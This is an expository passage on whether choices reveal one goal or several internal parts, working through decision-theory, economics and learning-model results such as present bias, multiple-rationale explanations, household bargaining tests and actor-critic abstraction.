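All these methods assume that a system has a goal and, separately, some way of pursuing it. *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) shows that a limited system can do well without this separation. It studies a task in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two ports whose chances of giving a reward change over time. One component of the ideal forager uses each outcome to update a belief about which port is currently better, and the other chooses a port based on that belief.

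The ideal forager needs unlimited precision to store its belief. Ma and Hermundstad considered small programs with a few internal states. Each state specifies a port to try, and the outcome determines the next state. The simplest useful program has two states. It stays at a port after a reward and leaves after a failure. We can read its states as the beliefs "this port is better" and "that port is better". Larger programs of this type have a row of states that represent increasing confidence in one port or the other, and with enough states they approach the ideal.

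The researchers then listed every distinct program with up to five states. Of the 268,536 programs, 4,230 did better than the simple two-state one, but only 58 of those had states and transitions that approximate updating a belief. In the other 98.6%, no arrangement of the states produced a clear scale of confidence. These programs collect rewards effectively, but they don't have separate parts for tracking the world and deciding what to do.

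This count treats every program as equally likely. It also covers only one task, and Ma and Hermundstad chose the task's settings so that there was plenty of room to improve on the two-state program. Real animals might mostly use the 58. But changing one state or transition in a good program tended to produce another good program, so evolution or learning could easily move from a belief-like program to one of the others without much loss.

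An observer would often find it hard to tell these programs apart. Ma and Hermundstad compared the programs' behaviour over sequences of up to ten choices and outcomes, and could not easily distinguish most of the good programs from the rest. An observer could therefore attribute beliefs and a goal to such a program and predict its choices fairly well, even though the program has no separate part for either.

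A change in what the animal needs could distinguish a forager with separate beliefs and goals from the small programs. Suppose the left port gives water, the right port gives food, and the animal has just drunk its fill. The forager could stop wanting water while keeping everything it has learned about the two ports. The small programs register only whether a reward arrived, so they would keep visiting the left port as before. Someone could make one of them avoid water only by changing its states or transitions, which also determine how it learns from each outcome.

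## Can choices show that there are several goals inside and not one?

People often plan to wait for a large reward, then take a smaller one when it becomes available. One explanation is that people have parts that differ in patience. Suppose a system has two parts that enjoy the same rewards, but for each period of delay, one part multiplies a reward's value by 0.5 and the other by 0.9. The system averages the two values and takes the option with the higher average.

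If it can have 100 now or 130 next period, it takes the 100, because the average value of the delayed 130 is only $130 \times 0.7 = 91$. But suppose it considers the same choice ten periods in advance:

$$100 \times \frac{0.5^{10} + 0.9^{10}}{2} \approx 17.5, \qquad 130 \times \frac{0.5^{11} + 0.9^{11}}{2} \approx 20.4$$

From this distance, the system prefers to wait. It keeps that preference until the 100 is one period away, and then changes its mind.

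The impatient part always prefers the 100, because waiting another period makes the 130 worth only 65 to it. The patient part always prefers the 130, which is still worth 117 to it after the same wait. But the impatient part puts almost no value on anything ten periods away, so it hardly affects the average for choices that distant.

Economists call this pattern present bias. Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that it appears whenever a system maximises a weighted sum of its parts' utilities and those parts value each period's rewards alike but don't all have the same discount factor. If the parts vote by majority instead, their choices can form a cycle, even when they disagree only about how to discount.

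The system could try to avoid changing its mind by adopting a fixed compromise, such as a discount factor of 0.7. Suppose someone then offers it 48 now and 100 in two periods' time, in return for 140 next period. The values of this deal are:

| Discount factor | Value of the deal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $48 - 70 + 25 = 3$ |
| 0.9 | $48 - 126 + 81 = 3$ |
| 0.7 | $48 - 98 + 49 = -1$ |

Both parts want the deal, but the compromise rejects it. Jackson and Yariv proved that every compromise has this problem. If a system's preferences vary smoothly, never depend on how far away a choice is, and always agree with its parts when the parts agree with each other, the system must use one part's discount factor and ignore every part whose discount factor differs. The agreement condition is much weaker than giving each part a veto, since it applies only when all the parts agree.

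In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) also put people in the position of the averaging system. Each participant acted as a planner who chose payments for other people with different discount factors. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, so nobody had to wait and the planners' own impatience could not affect the results. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Jackson and Yariv report that three quarters of the planners showed present bias and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

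A system with several parts can still carry out its plans. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes sticking to a plan from having the same preferences at every date. An individual with a fixed discount factor does both, but a group can do one without the other. The averaging system abandons its plan because it resets its parts to equal weight at each date. If it instead kept discounting from the day it made the plan, the patient part would have about 357 times the impatient part's weight by period 10, because $(0.9/0.5)^{10} \approx 357$. The system would then wait for the 130 as planned. But its preferences would depend on the date, since it would take the 100 in period 0 and turn down the same offer in period 10.

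### One self whose patience varies

A single self can make all of the averaging system's choices. It only has to multiply the value of a reward $t$ periods away by

$$D(t) = \frac{0.5^t + 0.9^t}{2}$$

This self is less patient about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay that starts later. Delaying a reward from now to the next period cuts its value by 30%, but delaying it from period 10 to period 11 cuts its value by only about 10%. Jackson and Yariv show that if a system has many parts, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average discount function becomes $D(t) = 1/(1+t)$. This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe the impatience of individual people and animals.

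A single self might discount like this for a good reason. Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about risk can produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a chooser doesn't mind waiting, but knows that promised rewards sometimes disappear. It believes that a reward's chance of surviving each period is either 0.5 or 0.9, and that the two are equally likely. A reward's expected value is then its size times the same $D(t)$ as in the averaging system.

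If the offer is still there in period 10, that is good evidence that the risk is low. The uncertain chooser now puts the odds at 357 to 1 in favour of the higher survival rate, so it waits for the 130, while the averaging system takes the 100. An observer who only asked both systems about their plans would miss this difference. But watching their choices wouldn't identify every two-part system, because one that kept discounting from the day of its plan would also wait.

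The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats the present and future selves of a person who discounts hyperbolically as parties to a bargain. Suppose a woman discounts by $D(t)$ and every five periods chooses between 100 immediately and 130 one period later. Valued from today, waiting now loses her 9, but waiting on the next three occasions would gain her 4.5, 2.9 and 1.7, or about 9.2 in all. If she expects that taking the 100 today would lead her to take it on those occasions too, she does better to wait. On this account, self-control doesn't require parts of the brain with incompatible goals, but her choices are harder to predict because they depend on what she expects of herself as well as on the rewards.

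Other economists describe two selves that exist at the same time. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a far-sighted planner and a series of doers who care only about the present. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later developed a similar model with a patient long-run self and short-sighted short-run selves. Suppose the long-run self has a discount factor of 0.9, so it values waiting for the 130 at 117, which is 17 more than taking the 100. If restraining the short-run self is equivalent to losing 20, the person takes the 100. But if she can commit herself before the short-run self is tempted, there is no such loss and she chooses to wait.

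This model makes a prediction that declining discounting alone does not. If the disutility of restraint is only 10, the person resists the 100, but she would still pay beforehand to have someone withdraw the offer and spare her the effort. A single self that discounts by $D(t)$ might pay to remove an option it expects to take, but it has no reason to pay to remove one it expects to refuse. But the choices in Fudenberg and Levine's model solve a single maximisation problem that includes the disutility of self-control, so an observer could describe the person as one self that dislikes temptation.

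Conflicting parts can also choose differently even if they have the same utility function for outcomes, as the neuroscientist Peter Dayan points out. *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, an online essay, draws on his account of three systems that influence human choice. One plans by predicting the results of each action, one repeats what has worked before, and one automatically approaches attractive things and withdraws from unpleasant ones. If someone learns to press a lever for cheese and then discovers that the cheese is poisoned, the planning system will stop pressing, but the habitual system will continue because it stored the value of pressing and not the reason for it.

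### How many goals can fit any choices?

Choices that no single utility function can fit might seem to be better evidence of several goals. Suppose an animal goes wherever there is most food, unless that place has a safety score below 4, in which case it goes to the safest place available. It knows three places:

| Place | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 1 | 8 |
| Meadow | 3 | 5 |
| Riverbank | 6 | 1 |

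If only the thicket and the meadow are available, the animal goes to the meadow. If the riverbank is also available, the animal rejects it as too dangerous, although it has the most food, and goes to the thicket. As with the isolated ants that changed their preference after experiencing a decoy, no utility function fits both choices. But two rankings, one by food and one by safety, can explain them.

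*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies explanations of this kind, in which an observer may use several rankings. A choice is explained if at least one ranking places the chosen option first among those available. The paper gives a similar example of a person who does the most moral thing unless it would harm him too much, in which case he does whatever is best for himself.

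With a slightly different rule, the animal's choices would not reveal its second goal. Suppose it goes to the place with the most food if that place's food score is at least 5, and otherwise goes to the safest place. It still has both goals, but a single ranking now fits all its choices. Places with a food score of at least 5 come first, in order of food, and the rest follow in order of safety. Whether choices reveal both goals therefore depends on the rule for combining them.

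Allowing more rankings also makes it easier to fit choices that have nothing to do with goals. Kalai and colleagues proved that with $N$ options, $N-1$ rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices. Suppose a system does not choose the meadow when every place is available. Each of the other $N-1$ places gets a ranking that puts it first and the meadow second. If the system chooses one of those places, the ranking with that place first explains the choice. If it chooses the meadow, some other place must be missing, and the ranking with the missing place first explains the choice because the meadow comes next.

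Even if a system picked at random from every possible set of options and then stuck to those picks, $N-1$ goals could explain its choices, where each goal is a ranking of the $N$ options. Kalai and colleagues showed that as the number of options grows, the proportion of choice patterns that need all $N-1$ rankings approaches 100%. When there are many options, explaining a system's choices with only two or three rankings is therefore significant, whereas $N-1$ rankings can explain any choices.

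But the smallest sufficient number of rankings doesn't show how many goals are inside. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine on the list is following one ranking by price and one simple rule. Yet Kalai and colleagues proved that explaining her choices from all possible lists drawn from $N$ wines takes $\log_2 N$ rankings, rounded up, which is ten for 1,024 wines. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a line from left to right would require far more, and for 10,000 candidates the theorem puts the number between 9,400 and 9,901. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may be better explained by the voter trying to balance two opposed considerations. Their method can't represent such a balance, because it explains each choice by a single ranking.

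In the models Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen studied, all the selves contribute to every choice. If a system just summed the selves' fixed utilities, the total would be an ordinary utility function, and making the riverbank available could not change its choice between the meadow and the thicket. Each self's influence must therefore depend on which options are available. For example, a self might count for more when its utility differs greatly between the best and worst of them.

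Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, showed that even an observer who knows exactly how the selves combine typically can't test such a model without a limit on the number of selves, because enough selves can reproduce any choices. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), they found that five selves per "mistake" are generally enough for rules that don't depend on the scale of the utilities. A mistake is a choice that changes when irrelevant options appear or disappear, like the animal's move from the meadow to the thicket. An observer who saw three mistakes could therefore usually explain them with 15 selves or fewer, whatever caused them. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves from a source other than the choices.

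### What a fixed number of parts can rule out

A model with several parts can be easy to refute if it specifies how many parts it has and what each one controls. Suppose one part of an animal decides whether to leave the nest, and another decides between going to a field and going to a wood. The first part likes the wood best, then the nest, then the field. The second prefers the field to the wood. Each part knows the other's preferences.

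Suppose an animal can go to the field, go to the wood or stay in its nest. If it can't reach the field, it goes to the wood. If it can't reach the wood, it stays in the nest. If it can't stay in the nest, it goes to the field. A single chooser would have to prefer the wood to the nest, the nest to the field and the field to the wood, and no utility function fits such a cycle. Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, use choices with this structure to show that a model with two players can explain behaviour that a model with one cannot.

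The two-part model also predicts that the animal will stay in the nest when all three places are available, because the first part expects the second to choose the field. If the animal went to either the field or the wood, the model would be wrong. Ray and Zhou found the exact conditions that choices must meet to fit a model of this kind, for any number of players who take turns and foresee each other's moves. The observer has to know who moves when and see what happens in every reduced version of the game, but needn't know what any player wants.

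Such tests can rule out very little when the parts act simultaneously. In *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, Carvajal (2004) considered players who each choose a number from a range, such as how much to produce. He found that a finite set of observations could show that the players were not each doing the best they could, given what the others did, but the restrictions are so weak that a researcher should expect the data to pass. The same data also can't rule out that the players are cooperating.

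### Couples and single people

Households are a good test of what choices can reveal, because researchers know how many people live in them. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out how a couple's purchases should differ from one person's, assuming that couples reach efficient agreements, in which neither partner could be better off without making the other worse off.

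Their test uses the effect of prices on purchases after compensation, meaning that when a price rises, the household also gets just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. If $x_i$ is the amount of good $i$ that it buys, $p_j$ is the price of good $j$ and $m$ is its money, the compensated effect is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial p_j} + x_j\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial m}$$

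For a single utility maximiser, these effects are symmetric ($S_{ij} = S_{ji}$), so a small rise in the price of bread changes purchases of tea by as much as an equal rise in the price of tea changes purchases of bread.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 8 coins and share them equally. Ann buys only tea, Ben divides his money equally between bread and cheese, and every price is 1 coin. Together they buy four units of tea, two of bread and two of cheese. If the price of bread rises slightly, compensation gives them 2 coins for each coin of the increase. Ann spends her half on tea, so tea purchases rise at a rate of one unit per coin. If the price of tea rises instead, compensation is 4 coins for each coin of the increase. Ben gets 2 of these and spends one on bread, so bread purchases also rise at a rate of one unit per coin. Because the two rates are equal, the couple passes the test for a single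 utility maximiser.

Now suppose that Ann's bargaining position improves when bread becomes more expensive relative to cheese, so that she gets one more of the couple's coins for each coin added to the price of bread. Purchases of tea then rise at a rate of two units per coin added to the price of bread, while purchases of bread still rise at a rate of one unit per coin added to the price of tea. The two effects are no longer symmetric, although Ann's and Ben's tastes have not changed.

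Symmetry fails in a limited way, however. Every price affects the bargain through the same quantity, the balance of power between the partners, and a shift in that balance always changes purchases in the same proportions. Here, each coin that moves from Ben to Ann adds one unit of tea and removes half a unit each of bread and cheese. The table of compensated effects must therefore equal a symmetric table plus a correction:

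$$S_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij} + u_i v_j$$

In this formula, $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $u_i$ is the effect of a shift in power on purchases of good $i$, and $v_j$ is the effect of the price of good $j$ on the balance of power. A correction of this form is a matrix of rank one. A household of three people could need two such corrections, and a household of $k$ people could need $k-1$. Data can violate the restriction for couples only if they cover at least five goods, because with fewer, any departure from symmetry can take this form.

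Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to surveys of household spending in Canada. The purchases of people living alone were compatible with symmetry, but those of couples were not. The couples also failed a test of income pooling, which requires purchases to depend on a household's total income and not on which partner receives it. But their purchases were compatible with all of the restrictions for two people who bargain efficiently.

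This is much stronger evidence than a good fit from a model with unlimited selves, because the theory predicted where and how the single-chooser model would fail, and the people living alone served as a comparison group. Failing to reject a model doesn't prove it, though, and some households may not bargain efficiently. Studies of farm production in low-income countries have found households that could have produced more by dividing their resources differently.

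The test also detects changes in the balance of power, not the number of people. If Ann and Ben split their money equally whatever the prices, they look like one person. Conversely, one person whose tastes vary with prices, such as someone who trusts expensive food more, might violate symmetry and so look like a couple.

Couples' decisions about when to consume raise the same question as the system with two discount factors. In the working paper *Consume Now or Later?*, Adams-Prassl, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) asked whether households change their plans because the individuals in them are inconsistent or because consistent partners differ and renegotiate. They found that limited differences in patience between partners were enough to explain the choices of 98.4% of the sample. The data therefore provide little evidence that individuals have inconsistent preferences over time. But they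 covered only a short period, which gave the households few chances to contradict the model.

### Changing the system to see how it responds

All these tests depend on the choices a system makes as prices or options change. An observer who can also change how the system or its surroundings work can run a stricter test. Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a group counts as one agent when a single-agent model correctly predicts the effects of such changes, which they call interventions. They compare a detailed model of every part with a simpler model of the whole, and specify which interventions in the detailed model correspond to which in the simpler one. The simpler model is valid if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result always gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention in the simpler model.

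Actor–critic learning, in which an actor follows a critic's predictions of reward, passes this test. Suppose going left yields a reward of 3 and going right yields 5. The critic learns to predict 3 and 5, and the actor goes right. If someone raises the reward on the left to 8, the critic revises its prediction and the actor goes left. A model of a single reward-maximising agent predicts both choices.

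The actor and critic together act to bring about states that yield reward, but when researchers analysed them separately, neither seemed to have a reason to influence the state of the world. The actor's only goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's only goal is accuracy. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the one-agent model is a valid summary of the pair in a problem with a single decision, which explains how the whole can have an incentive that neither part has.

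The proof covers changes to how actions lead to states and rewards, but the one-agent model leaves out the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions at 3 for left and 5 for right, then raised the reward on the left to 8, the actor would keep going right. An observer who could change only how actions lead to states and rewards would find one goal. To find two parts with different jobs, the observer would also have to interfere with the critic.

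Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that if every part of a system follows a fixed rule, whatever happens to the rest of the system, the whole can't be an agent that adapts its behaviour to its circumstances. This holds provided that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the parts act. For example, the purchases of the two sub-agents that always spend 4 coins each on their favourite goods pass GARP, but the sub-agents would go on buying the second good even if someone made it worthless to the whole system.

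To see how well the one-agent model works for larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much pollution to produce. A citizen's utility is

$$U = a\,q - b\,q^2 - d\,Q^2$$

where $q$ is her own country's pollution and $Q$ is the total for all five countries. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary between citizens. The researchers changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the outcome of the votes. They then treated each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the country's.

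They tried three ways of voting. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences and pay for the effect of their reports on others, which makes honesty their best policy. The country then chooses the level with the highest total utility. In median voting, it chooses the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, one citizen, picked by chance, decides. The table compares the one-agent model's average error with that of a baseline that always predicts the outcome from before the change:

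| Voting rule | Baseline error | One-agent error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The result for VCG voting follows almost directly from the set-up. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, and its coefficients are the sums of theirs. A country that maximises this sum is exactly the agent the model assumes, so the small remaining error must come from the estimation. The success with median voting is more interesting, because the median citizen can change when preferences do, and the new one may care more or less about the world's total pollution.

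Despite the failure under a random dictator, each of the country's choices serves a goal, because it is the best one for the citizen who makes it. An observer who knew which citizen had been drawn could predict the choice. But the country has no single goal that persists from one draw to the next. For the other two rules, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that changing people's preferences has no effect. A model of several voting blocs in each country would be a more demanding comparison.

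The successful predictions also don't show that a country has only one goal inside, because the researchers gave every citizen her own. To find those goals, an observer would have to change one citizen at a time. Suppose three citizens prefer pollution levels of 2, 5 and 6, differ only in $a$, and care nothing about the world's total. If the third citizen's preferred level rises from 6 to 12, a country with median voting still chooses 5. Under VCG voting, the country chooses the average, which rises from about 4.3 to 6.3. Under a random dictator, the country's choice changes only if the third citizen is the dictator, in which case it rises from 6 to 12.
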